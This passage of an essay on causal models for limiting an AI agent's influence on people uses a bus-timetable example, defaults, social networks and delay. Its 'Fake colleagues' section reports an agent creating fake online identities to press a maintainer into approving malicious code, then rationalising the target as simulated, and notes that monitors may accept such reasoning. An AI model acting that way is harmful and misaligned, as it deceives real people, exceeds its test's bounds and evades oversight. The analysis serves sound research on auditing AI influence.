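The model no longer contains the meetings, but the number 0.10 includes their effect. Modellers call this marginalisation. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) proves that, under a certain condition, removing variables this way doesn't change the answer to any question about interventions on the remaining ones. The condition matters for models with feedback loops. In a model without loops, like this one, substitution always works.

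The matching rule for diagrams is called latent projection. *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Interventional Distributions in Latent Variable Causal Models* (2012) describes it as drawing an arrow between two remaining variables wherever a directed path connects them through omitted variables alone. The path from timetable to meetings to vote thus becomes an arrow from timetable to vote. The no-market model comes from a cruder operation, which deletes the variable and every arrow that touches it. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) notes that restricting a diagram to fewer variables can lose causal connections that latent projection keeps.

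A model can therefore leave out a mediator (a variable on the route between the action and the protected variable) without hiding any influence, as long as an arrow replaces the omitted route. This helps anyone building a reference model, because nobody could list every conversation through which a timetable might affect a vote. They need only the overall effect, which they might estimate by trying the timetable in some districts and not in others. An agent that learns only a general link between its timetables and later votes can also apply a ban on total effects without knowing anything about the market.

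But the shortcut model doesn't show how the timetable changed the vote. Residents might have voted yes because the buses ran on time, which few people would call illegitimate influence, or because they never heard the case against. An arrow labelled 0.10 is consistent with both explanations. And if the town also wanted a rule protecting its residents' contact with the opposition, the shortcut model would have no variable for that rule to refer to.

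If the model includes the mediators, an auditor can test one route at a time. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the method for a case where gender affects both salary and reliability, and both affect whether someone repays a loan. To isolate the route through salary, an auditor keeps reliability at its actual value. In the bus town, an auditor could keep each resident's satisfaction with the buses at its actual value and vary only the meetings.

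### Merged variables

A model can also include a mediator but represent it too coarsely. Suppose supporters of the mandate also run a stall at the market, and the auditors' model has a single variable for "talked politics at the market". A timetable that keeps people away from the opponents and one that keeps them away from the supporters could reduce this variable by the same amount while moving the vote in opposite directions.

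In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines describe a medical version of the problem. Researchers measure total cholesterol without knowing that it has two components, LDL, which tends to cause heart disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it. Total cholesterol is "medium" if one component is high and the other low. The chance of heart disease is then 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on heart disease, because the effect depends on which component is made high.

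A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. The researchers would use a particular drug or diet, get a number such as 0.1, and have no sign that another treatment with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines consider that answer misleading and prefer to report the whole range or "can't tell", or to put probabilities on the hidden possibilities. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some real experiments that used diets to change total cholesterol found that raising it reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite.

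Merging variables does no harm when every way of reaching a given merged value has the same consequences. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines make the risk depend only on total cholesterol, so "medium" means a risk of 0.3 whichever component is high. But researchers who have only the merged variable may not be able to tell which version applies.

The same applies to D, which stands for hundreds of decisions about departure times. If the auditors tested a timetable that cut early morning buses and found no effect on votes, they would learn little about one that cut buses on market day, even though both count as "a new timetable" in their model.

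### What the digital mind has to gain

None of these calculations depends on what the digital mind wants. Suppose it values the yes-share at 10 points per unit, so a yes-share of 0.45 is worth 4.5 points. Suppose also that running the new timetable subtracts 0.5 points.

First give it the full model and a rule that blocks only messages to voters. The new timetable sends no messages, so the digital mind compares

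old timetable: 10 × 0.45 = 4.5

new timetable: 10 × 0.55 − 0.5 = 5.0

The digital mind adopts the new timetable only because of its effect on the vote. If the yes-share were going to be 0.55 anyway, the old timetable would score 5.5 and the digital mind would keep it. It therefore intends to change the vote, under Ward and colleagues' definition. The rule fails because it doesn't cover every route to the vote that the digital mind knows about.

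If a path-specific objective replaces that rule, it scores each timetable with the vote held at its baseline value. The old timetable still scores 4.5, but the new one scores 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.0, so the digital mind keeps the old one. With only messages blocked, it would have switched to the new timetable for any loss below 1.0 point, because the extra votes add 1.0 point to its score.

Now suppose the new timetable saves 0.5 points instead of costing 0.5, and the digital mind uses the no-market model. It expects the yes-share to stay at 0.45, so it compares 4.5 points for the old timetable with 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.0 for the new one. It adopts the new timetable to save money, and the yes-share rises to 0.55 without its knowledge. According to its own model, it complies with all three forms of the ban.

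A digital mind with the full model and the path-specific objective would make the same choice, by the same 5.0 to 4.5. It would know that the vote was going to move but would ignore this. In this town, the two systems choose alike whatever the timetable costs, so nobody could tell from their choices which one was ignorant of the effect on the vote and which was disregarding it. The difference would matter to someone who could question them, because only the system with the full model could warn the town about the vote.

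### Asking afterwards what caused a vote

After the vote, an investigator might ask the narrower question of whether the timetable caused this particular resident to vote yes. Philosophers call the causation of a single event actual causation. The simplest test for it, common in negligence law, is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. This test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the same event.

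*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) illustrates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. The but-for test therefore implies that her throw was not a cause of the shattering, which seems wrong.

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, an event is roughly a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, meaning a setting of the other variables that may differ from their actual values. As a safeguard, the definition also requires that the outcome still occur under that contingency when the supposed cause is in place, even if the investigator returns variables along the route to their actual values.

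A simple model has three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters. The bottle shatters if either child throws. When both throw, each throw counts as a cause, because the shattering would have depended on it if the other child hadn't thrown.

A more detailed model adds two variables, one for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and one for whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. Billy's rock hits an intact bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, the investigator supposes that Suzy didn't throw, which makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never actually hit an intact bottle, and if the investigator resets that variable to its actual value, the bottle stays whole even though he throws. His throw therefore fails the safeguard and no longer counts as a cause,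 while Suzy's passes.

The bus town can have the same structure. Suppose a resident can reach the market only by bus, and the police close the market road on the day the new timetable starts. Either alone would have kept her at home. In a model with only the timetable, the closure and her absence, both count as causes. If the model also has a variable for whether the closure turned her bus back, the closure no longer counts as a cause, because the new timetable had left her no bus to turn back. If she had instead cancelled her trip the night before, when the police announced the closure, adding a variable for that decision would mean the timetable no longer counted as a cause. The extra detail can therefore count for or against the digital mind. The new timetable's total effect on this resident is zero in every version, because she would have missed the market under the old one too.

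Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that an investigator who wants to blame one potential cause and clear another needs a variable whose value depends on which of them was responsible. In a trial over a shooting with two gunmen, this might be the side the bullet entered from. Their intuition is that adding a step along an existing path, such as a small brush fire between a lightning strike and a forest fire, should not change the verdict, but they leave the exact conditions to later research. Adding variables for the two hits did change the verdict, and it also created a new path, from Suzy's hit through Billy's miss to the bottle.

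The intuition does not hold for every version of the definition. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring when fish are waiting at a lock. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock's operator fail to raise the alert. Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator raises the alert. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock's failure if the model links the two directly, but not if it has an intermediate variable for "no alert". The lock behaves identically in both models, and both have the same number of paths.

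Under the updated definition that Halpern and Hitchcock use, the public is not a cause in either doorbell model, but Caltais and colleagues show that this definition can still give different verdicts in other pairs of equivalent models. They get full agreement only with a third, modified definition, which allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. When a system combines basic failures using only "and" and "or", this definition's verdicts on those failures depend only on which combinations of them bring the system down. This result doesn't cover the model of the rock-throwers, which needs a "not" because Billy's rock hits an intact bottle only if Suzy's does not.

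### When extra detail stops changing the verdict

Halpern asked how unstable these verdicts can get. To keep the question fair, he allowed only conservative extensions, which add variables without changing what the old model implied about the old ones. If we set some of the old variables to any values we like, the remaining old variables must take the same values as they would have in the old model.

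The full model is a conservative extension of the shortcut model, because the timetable adds 0.10 to the yes-share in both. Halpern proved that a conservative extension preserves every statement about interventions that mentions only the old variables. A statement of the timetable's total effect on the vote mentions only those variables, so no conservative extension can change that effect. The full model is not a conservative extension of the no-market model, because it corrects the effect from 0 to 0.10.

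Actual causation is less stable. Halpern constructed an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the last, in which the answer to "Did A cause B?" alternates between no and yes for ever. A bus version could begin with a timetable and a resident's yes vote that have nothing to do with each other:

1. In the starting model, no setting of the variables makes her vote depend on the timetable, so the timetable is not a cause.
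2. Add a condition that normally holds, for instance that the local radio is on air. Suppose she would vote no if the radio were off air and the old timetable were running. Her vote now depends on the timetable in one contingency, so the new timetable becomes a cause of her yes. But the radio was on air, and with it on air she votes yes under either timetable, just as in the starting model.
3. Add a second variable that normally copies the first, such as a signal light at the radio station. Let her vote no under the old timetable only if both are off, and under the new timetable if the two disagree. The contingency that made the timetable a cause now fails the safeguard. Under the new timetable, if the light stays off while the radio returns to its normal state, she votes no. The timetable is not a cause any more.

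Adding another pair of variables repeats the cycle. The light makes little sense in a story about voting, but Halpern doesn't think the result is a problem in practice. People revise their judgements of cause as they learn more about how things work, but most of the details they discover late matter only in very unusual circumstances.

He makes this precise by ranking situations by how normal they are and letting the investigator consider only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened. If it is abnormal for the added variables to depart from their equations, a single event that was not a cause cannot become one through a conservative extension. The radio going off air is such a departure, so the investigator can no longer consider it. A cause can still become a non-cause, as Billy's throw did, but it can't then become a cause again. Combinations of events are slightly less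 stable. In Halpern's example, two optical scanners record a vote, and their readings taken together go from not being a cause to being one and back again.

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from sequences like these that a lawyer can fairly object to any one model in the sequence if the verdict keeps changing as investigators add detail. If the verdict stops changing at some point, they consider that a strong reason to accept the model at that point.

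Stability requires somebody to decide what is normal. Halpern admits that his condition is strong, and Halpern and Hitchcock warn that a modeller could make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking. They list several influences on people's sense of what is normal, including statistical frequency, moral norms and institutional policies. In one experiment they describe, a department allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens, and people were more likely to name a professor's taking a pen as a cause. This criterion is worrying when a digital mind has run the buses for ten years, because its own timetable has become the normal one, and an investigator who ignores less normal alternatives will never compare that timetable with anything else.

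### Which preference the rule protects

In all five models, the protected variable was the vote. But residents' "preferences" could mean several other things, and the effect of a rule that protects them depends on which meaning the rule uses, even in the full model.

A stated preference is what a resident tells a pollster. If pollsters ask before anybody has been to the market, 60 per cent of residents favour the mandate under either timetable, so the effect is zero. A revealed preference is what her choice shows. Here the choice is her vote, and the effect is 0.10. A reflective preference is what she would want after hearing the arguments on both sides. Suppose everyone already knows the case for the mandate and the opponents at the market present the case against it fairly. Each resident's reflective preference is then the vote she would cast after meeting them, so the yes-share is 0.35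 under either timetable and the effect is again zero.

The reflective definition therefore permits a timetable that works by preventing reflection. The town could instead protect whether a resident's vote matches her reflective preference. Under the old timetable, the 40 per cent of residents who don't meet the opponents vote yes with probability 0.60 instead of 0.35, so 10 per cent of all residents vote against their reflective preference. Under the new timetable, 80 per cent don't meet the opponents, so the mismatch rises to 20 per cent. The effect is 0.10, so the digital mind would break the rule.

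The values a variable can take matter too. If a vote can only be yes or no, the model can't represent a resident who misses the vote because her bus no longer runs. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the same problem with a variable for whether a man dies shortly before his 80th birthday or lives on. Both values require that he was born, so in that model his birth can't be a cause of his death.

A model may also need separate variables for the same thing at different times. Suppose the digital mind changes the timetable because support for the mandate is low, and the change then raises support. If the model has only one variable for support, the timetable is both its effect and its cause. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, in which a careless camper goes camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and starts a fire if he goes. They use one variable for a fire in May and another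 for a fire in June. A model of the town would likewise need separate variables for support before and after the change, and a rule that protected only the earlier one would permit the new timetable.

Finally, a modeller can change a verdict by recoding the variables, without losing any information. Halpern shows this with a story about canvassers, based on an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. Alice reports which party Betty prefers, and David reports which party Edward prefers. If the model has a variable for each report, David's report has no effect on the canvassers' record of Betty's preference. The modeller can replace Alice's report with a variable for whether the two reports agree, which together with David's report still determines Alice's. But changing David's report while holding the agreement fixed now changes Betty's record, so his report becomes a cause of it.

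Hall thinks this result is silly. Halpern replies that the recoded model would be right for a different story. In that story, the canvassers ask Carol, who knows only whether Betty and Edward agree, and they work out Betty's preference from Carol's answer and David's report. Choosing between the two models requires knowing how the canvassers actually got their information.

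## Surroundings, other people and delay: three routes that models leave out

A designer who models how an agent influences people will probably start with what the agent tells them. The agent can also influence them through their surroundings, through other people, and through changes too slow to show up in a short forecast. The bus timetable influenced residents in all three ways. It changed how they could travel, kept many of them from meeting the mandate's opponents, and affected a vote three months later.

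### Surroundings

An agent can change what a person chooses without addressing her. It can change prices, rearrange a page, add or remove an option, or set a different default (what happens if she does nothing).

Suppose an AI system administers a company's pension plan. Under opt-in enrolment, new employees join only if they fill in a form. Under automatic enrolment, they join unless they fill in a form. Both arrangements offer the same options, and the form takes a few minutes. In a simple model of choice, an employee weighs the advantages and disadvantages of each option and picks the one she prefers. The default barely changes these, so the modeller sees no reason to draw an arrow from the default to her choice.

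Real employees behave differently. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied automatic enrolment in a 401(k), an American retirement plan that employees pay part of their salary into. Employees hired under automatic enrolment were significantly more likely to take part than those hired before it. Many also kept the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

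In *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings*, Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied a British employer that had offered opt-in saving from wages for years, then switched to automatic enrolment for new employees only. Eighteen months after joining, employees were 48 percentage points more likely to take part under automatic enrolment than under opt-in, and their average balance was £193 higher. In another of the experiments, the difference in participation after nine months was also 48 points.

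Madrian and Shea give two explanations for why employees keep the default. They may do so out of inertia, or because they take the default as investment advice. Inertia affects what an employee does without changing her beliefs or preferences, whereas apparent advice changes her beliefs. A rule that protects only beliefs would therefore cover apparent advice but not inertia. A rule that protects choices would cover both, provided the model has an arrow from the default to the choice.

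Automatic enrolment raises long-run saving much less than first-year results suggest. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. The policies applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from employees' first year, with optimistic assumptions about how many accept the increases, suggests that the policies raise saving by 2.6 per cent of income. The researchers' most complete estimate is 0.6 per cent.

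They give several reasons for the difference. Employees without automatic policies raise their own contributions over time and partly catch up. Many people also refuse the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 firms, 43 per cent accepted the first increase and only 29 per cent accepted the third. Others leave the firm before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdraw 42 per cent of their account balances as cash. Nine firms is a small sample, so the average effect elsewhere could differ substantially.

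A model that covers only the first year leaves out most of this and overstates the effect more than fourfold. Omissions can therefore make a ban too strict as well as too lax.

If the AI system's model has no arrow from the pension default to employees' choices, automatic enrolment complies with all three forms of the ban. If the model has that arrow, automatic enrolment breaks the strict ban, and whether it breaks the two milder bans depends on what the system gains. A system that earns a fee for each saver has an instrumental control incentive on employees' choices, and it may intend to change them. A system that switches to automatic enrolment only to simplify the payroll complies with both milder bans, even if it knows that participation will rise by 48 points.

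### Interference and ordinary action

The strict ban is hard to apply to defaults because a pension plan has to have one. Whether the baseline is opt-in or automatic enrolment, switching to the other breaks the ban. Requiring every new employee to make a choice would also change what some of them do. In practice, the ban would preserve whichever arrangement the designers happened to start with.

The problem extends far beyond pensions, because people constantly change each other's options. A traveller who buys the last seat on a train removes an option from the next person in the queue, and a new café gives everyone on the street another place to have lunch. A ban that counted every such change as interference would forbid almost everything an agent could do.

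A narrower ban could depend on how the change works on the person. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of influence between AI agents, and the distinctions carry over to people. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target uses in its reasoning. Deception supplies false information. Coercion threatens and imposes penalties. A rule against deception and coercion would permit the cases of the train passenger and the café owner, but it would also permit the pension default, which contains no lie or threat, and the bus timetable, which removes a chance to hear an argument.

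Another way is to ask why the agent made the change. A landlord who raises the rent to pay for a new roof and one who raises it to drive out a tenant before a local election may have the same effect on the tenant. Only the second landlord gains by changing what the tenant does, so the ban on using people's choices as a means separates the two cases. The ban does not cover an agent that closes the only road to a polling station to save on repairs, because the agent gains nothing from the lost votes, yet most people would call this interference.

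The road and the train seat seem to differ because voters had a claim to the road, while nobody had a claim to the last seat until somebody bought it. A causal model doesn't include such claims. Designers can add them by listing the options people are entitled to keep, such as access to a polling station, and making each a protected variable. They can also set the baseline to what people are owed instead of what would have happened otherwise. A causal model can then estimate whether an action takes those options away, but the list has to come from law or ethics.

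Even a clear list leaves hard cases where an option remains open but people give up more by choosing it. Choi and colleagues note that British employees did not opt out of workplace pensions significantly more often as the minimum contribution rose from 2 to 5 to 8 per cent of income. But employees who opted out also lost more, because the employer's contribution rose from 1 to 2 to 3 per cent. They may have stayed in through inertia or because the terms were good, and a model with one arrow from the policy to the choice would not distinguish between these explanations.

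### Other people

A model of how an agent influences someone often treats the people around that person as background. A modeller who fixes what those people do leaves out any influence that passes through them, as in the fixed-market model of the bus town. Fixing only how they respond to events keeps that influence in the model, but the predictions fail if people start responding differently, for instance because a journalist stops trusting the agent's press releases.

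Two experiments on Facebook suggest that this route can be stronger than the direct one. On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, most adult American users saw a banner above their news feed. It reminded them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, named friends who had already voted, and had a button for telling others they had voted. Most users could also see stories in their feed about friends who had used the button. Small groups chosen at random got only the banner, only the stories, or neither.

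Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched about 15 million users with public voting records. The banner and the stories together raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points among the people who received them. Each close friend who received the banner raised a user's own chance of voting by 0.10 points. Users had about five close friends each, so for every person who voted because of the messages, the number of friends who also voted because of them was about

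5 × 0.10 / 0.24 ≈ 2

Jones and colleagues estimate that the 2012 experiment brought out about 90,000 voters directly and 180,000 through their friends. For the 2010 experiment, the corresponding estimates were 60,000 and 280,000.

These figures have some weaknesses. The direct effect in 2012 was distinguishable from chance only after the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. The stories in the feed had no detectable effect on friends, which suggests that the strength of this route depends on the details of the message. The experiments also measured whether people voted, not what they believed. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* reports an experiment in which official information changed the opinions of people who read it, but did not significantly change the opinions of people whose friends had read it. *The social contagion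 of temporal discounting in small social networks* points out that, without random assignment, it is hard to separate influence between friends from the tendency of similar people to become friends.

The Facebook experiment also shows how a model can end up without this route. In 2012, 96 per cent of users were in the group that got both the banner and the stories, so even users who got neither had many friends who had seen the banner. Comparing users who got both with users who got neither therefore reveals the direct effect but not the effect through friends, which reached both groups. A platform that built its causal model from such comparisons would get the direct route roughly right and leave out the larger one. Suppose a ban allowed a message to change turnout by at most 100,000 votes. The banner would pass in a model with only the direct route, where its effect is 90,000 votes, even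 though its effect is 270,000 in a model with both routes.

The milder bans would also depend on the missing arrows if the platform rewarded its system for turnout. The system would then gain from influencing the friends, but only a model with arrows from one user to another would show this. If the platform instead rewarded clicks on the banner, all 270,000 extra votes would be side effects, which the milder bans permit in any model.

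### Agent-specific effects

If a model does include other people, an auditor may want to know how much of an effect passes through them. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) develops a measure of this. In its main example, an AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override each suggestion. The system suggests treatment C, and the patient does badly. An analyst works out that the patient would probably have recovered if the system had suggested treatment E. That might be because E is a better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden E.

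To isolate the clinician's part, the measure uses three scenarios. In the E scenario, the system suggests E and everything else follows naturally. In the C scenario, it suggests C and everything else follows naturally. In the mixed scenario, the system suggests C and then takes the same later actions as in the C scenario, but the clinician does whatever she would have done in the E scenario. The clinician-specific effect is then

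P(recovery in the mixed scenario) − P(recovery in the C scenario)

Suppose treatment E would have made the patient critical, and the clinician would then have taken over. Under treatment C, the patient is out of danger for now and the clinician leaves the treatment to the system. In the mixed scenario, the patient gets C but the clinician takes over anyway. If the chance of recovery is 0.5 under C and 0.7 in the mixed scenario, the clinician-specific effect is 0.2.

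A path-specific effect can't express this, because it uses only two scenarios. For each arrow in the diagram, the analyst decides whether it carries the value from the E scenario or the C scenario. To isolate the clinician, the analyst might let the clinician see suggestion E while the patient's body reacts as if to C. But suppose the clinician ignores suggestions and takes over only when a patient is critical. The patient reacts as if to C and never becomes critical, so the clinician never takes over. The path-specific effect is therefore always zero, although suggesting E would have changed what the clinician did.

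The analyst could fix this by letting the patient react to E. Then the clinician responds, but the measure also includes treatment E's direct effect on the patient, so it can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the system. The mixed scenario avoids both errors because it takes the clinician's actions from a world where the patient received E and applies them in a world where the patient received C.

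The same structure is common when an agent influences people. For example, a newspaper editor might never read anything the bus operator sends her but still report on how crowded the buses are. The operator influences her reports by changing the buses, and her reports influence residents. An auditor who removed the operator's effect on the buses to isolate its effect on the editor would find no effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest adding agent-specific effects to existing work on incentives, manipulation and intention. A ban could then limit an agent's effect on voters through the press while leaving it free to improve the buses.

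However, Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that the agent-specific effect cannot in general be determined from data, even experimental data, if the outcome comes more than one time step after the action. To estimate it, they assume that each variable's values have a known order and that raising the background noise never moves the variable down in that order. In their tests, using the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate.

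In simulated sepsis cases, they applied the method to alternative suggestions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. With a fairly trusting clinician, close to 40 per cent of these had a clinician-specific effect above 75 percentage points. Judging the system by total effect alone would have attributed much of the clinician's contribution to the system's suggestions. The method can separate out the clinician's effect only because the clinician is in the model, and it would assign no effect to a nurse whom the modeller had left out.

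### Fake colleagues

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that a model had tried to create this kind of route for itself. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

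In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer had to approve the code, so Mythos 5 created several fake online identities and used them to press for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes its behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task, which an error in the instructions sometimes made harder. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off some safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. It cautions that a few events under these conditions do not show how likely such behaviour is under others.

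An auditor who watches how an agent influences a maintainer might record the messages the agent sends under its own name and treat comments from other users as background. This simplification is common, and an agent can exploit it by commenting under fake identities. The auditor's model then shows several independent people supporting the agent's request. It has no arrow from the agent to those people, so it leaves out most of the pressure the agent puts on the maintainer.

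The three bans apply differently to the attempt. The maintainer refused the code, so the attempt would not break a strict ban that counted only effects on the final decision. A strict ban on expected effects could cover it, since the fake identities presumably made approval more likely. The ban on using people as a means clearly applies, because the agent's plan depended on the maintainer's approval.

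The ban on intended effects depends on what the agent believed about the maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it believed this, it intended to change a character's decision, not a person's, much as Louis intended to kill his uncle but not the pedestrian. A ban on intentionally influencing real people would then miss the attempt if it were applied using the agent's own model.

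But it is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed this. Järviniemi and colleagues judged many of its reasons invalid. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants. As the researchers added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone, but it attacked just as often. Several other models showed a similar, mostly smaller, gap between their answers and their actions.

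This makes "the agent's model" hard to determine even for a system that can describe its beliefs in English. An auditor would conclude from the system's answers that its model included a real person, but might conclude from its reasoning during the task that it did not. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning, and warn that monitors may accept the faulty justifications. A ban that excuses influence on people the agent thinks are simulated gives such justifications too much weight.

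An AI system can also influence a person through another AI system. In one test by Smith and colleagues, two AI agents researched a problem and shared an online forum. Instructing one agent to persuade the other to change direction raised the rate at which the other did so by about 21 percentage points. Smith and colleagues stress that influence between agents is often harmless or useful, as when agents correct each other's mistakes. But if a person relies on the second agent's advice, the first agent can influence her beliefs by influencing that advice. A causal model leaves this route out if it treats the second agent as a fixed tool whose recommendations depend only on what the person asks.

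### Delay

Some influence takes effect after the period an agent plans for. Many reinforcement learners discount future rewards, which means that they multiply a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step they have to wait for it. If the number is 0.99 and a step is one day, a reward a year away counts for

0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.026

or less than 3 per cent of the same reward today. Mistakes about what happens in a year hardly change such an agent's score, so its training gives it little reason to predict that far ahead. An agent that ignores everything beyond a fixed horizon cannot gain from influence that pays off later, and it complies with the ban on use as a means as far as that influence is concerned. It may still cause the influence.

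Delay also lets small effects build up. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from changing support for a policy by more than 0.2 percentage points in any one step. The agent changes it by 0.1 points per step, so each step complies. After 100 steps, the total change is

100 × 0.1 = 10 points

A limit on the total change, like the one in *Constructive Alignment*, closes this gap if the designers measure the change against how support would have developed if the agent had been absent from the start. At step 100, that difference is 10 points. If the designers instead recalculate the baseline at each step from people's current opinions, the difference is 0.1 points every time, because the baseline at step 100 already includes the 9.9 points that the agent has added.

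Small effects do not always add up, because people may drift back to their earlier views. Let r be the fraction of the accumulated change that survives from one step to the next. If r is below 1, the total change after n steps is

0.1 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

| Fraction that survives each step | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 6.34 |
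| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The first step looks the same in every row, so measuring a single step cannot distinguish an agent that will change support by 1 point from one that will change it by 10. The pension studies give some reason to expect effects to fade, since the effect on saving was much smaller in the long run than in the first year. But in the British experiment, automatic enrolment still made a 48-point difference to participation after 18 months. How much of an effect lasts seems to depend heavily on what the agent is influencing.

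A model learned from data may lack the arrow for a small effect. In the Facebook experiment, more than 14 million people received both messages and about 150,000 received neither, yet the 95 per cent confidence interval for the direct effect ran from 0.03 to 0.44 percentage points. An effect of 0.1 points would probably have been indistinguishable from zero. A modeller who keeps only the arrows that the data clearly support would drop the arrow for such an effect, and her model would then predict no change after 100 steps.

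### How the length of a time step changes the arrows

A causal graph of a process divides it into time steps, and the length of the steps determines which arrows the graph needs. Suppose a recommender's political posts change a user's opinion by 0.001 points per hour. An engineer who wants to predict the user's clicks in the next hour can treat the opinion as constant, so an hourly graph has no arrow from posts to opinion. After 10,000 hours (about 14 months), the opinion has moved by 10 points, so a graph with one step per year would need the arrow.

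The hourly graph is off by only 0.001 points for any single hour. It is a mistake, however, to run it forward for 10,000 steps or to infer from its missing arrow that there is no long-run effect. According to that graph, the system complies with all three bans for as long as it operates.

An hourly graph can also lack a direct arrow because the influence takes several steps, as when a post reaches the user through her friends a day later. A test that covers only one step will miss this influence. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' diagrams of the sepsis case, more steps add more routes. With one step, a suggested treatment affects the outcome either directly or through the clinician's decision to override it. With two steps, it also changes the patient's condition in between, which affects what the clinician and the AI system do next.

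Longer steps can create loops, which the graphical tests for incentives assume are absent. Over a year, the posts and the user's opinion affect each other, so a yearly graph with one variable for each has a loop. Designers can avoid it by keeping the hourly steps and adding an arrow for the tiny effect of posts on opinion. But to estimate an hourly effect of 0.001 points, they would have to follow users' opinions for months and work backwards, and an engineer who only wants to predict the next hour's clicks has no reason to do that.

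## Whether a capable agent can use a route it does not represent

The digital mind with the no-market model changed the vote by accident. It could not have searched for the timetable that wins the most votes, because its model predicted the same vote under every timetable. An agent can deliberately steer a vote through a bus timetable only if its model includes the effect of timetables on votes. A ban interpreted using that model then covers the route.

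One could therefore argue that the problem of unmodelled routes shrinks as agents become more capable, because an agent with a poor model influences people only haphazardly, and improving the model leaves fewer routes unmodelled. The ban would then cover more of the agent's influence.

### What the world-model theorems support

Two theorems give this argument its best support. The first, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, concerns an agent that makes a single decision after seeing some of the variables in its environment. An experimenter changes the environment by intervening on its variables, for instance by setting one to a fixed value, adding a constant to it, or choosing at random between such changes. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new environment. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

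A made-up bet shows why low regret requires an accurate model. The agent can take a certain 0.5 points, or bet on a variable Y and win 1 point if Y = 1. The experimenter announces that she will set another variable, X, to 1 with probability q, and otherwise set Y to 0. If setting X to 1 leads to Y = 1 with probability 0.8, the bet is worth 0.8q points on average, so the agent should bet whenever q is above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. An agent whose model has 0.6 in place of 0.8 bets only when q is above 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. At q = 0.8, it takes the certain 0.5 points instead of a bet worth 0.64.

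Richens and Everitt proved that, outside finely tuned cases, an agent with no regret under any such change must have learned the exact causal graph and probabilities for every variable that affects its utility. If the agent has a small regret δ, its model is approximately right, with errors that grow in proportion to δ, and its graph may lack arrows for weak effects.

Two conditions limit the theorem's use here. First, it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect any other variable that affects its utility. A weather forecaster meets this condition, but a recommender whose posts change opinions and thereby clicks does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. Second, the theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's utility. If the bus operator cares only about fuel and punctuality, it can have zero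 regret without modelling votes.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. It receives goals with up to n sub-goals in sequence, such as "reach the depot, then the station". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. (In this theorem, δ is a failure rate.) The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, and the error satisfies

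|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

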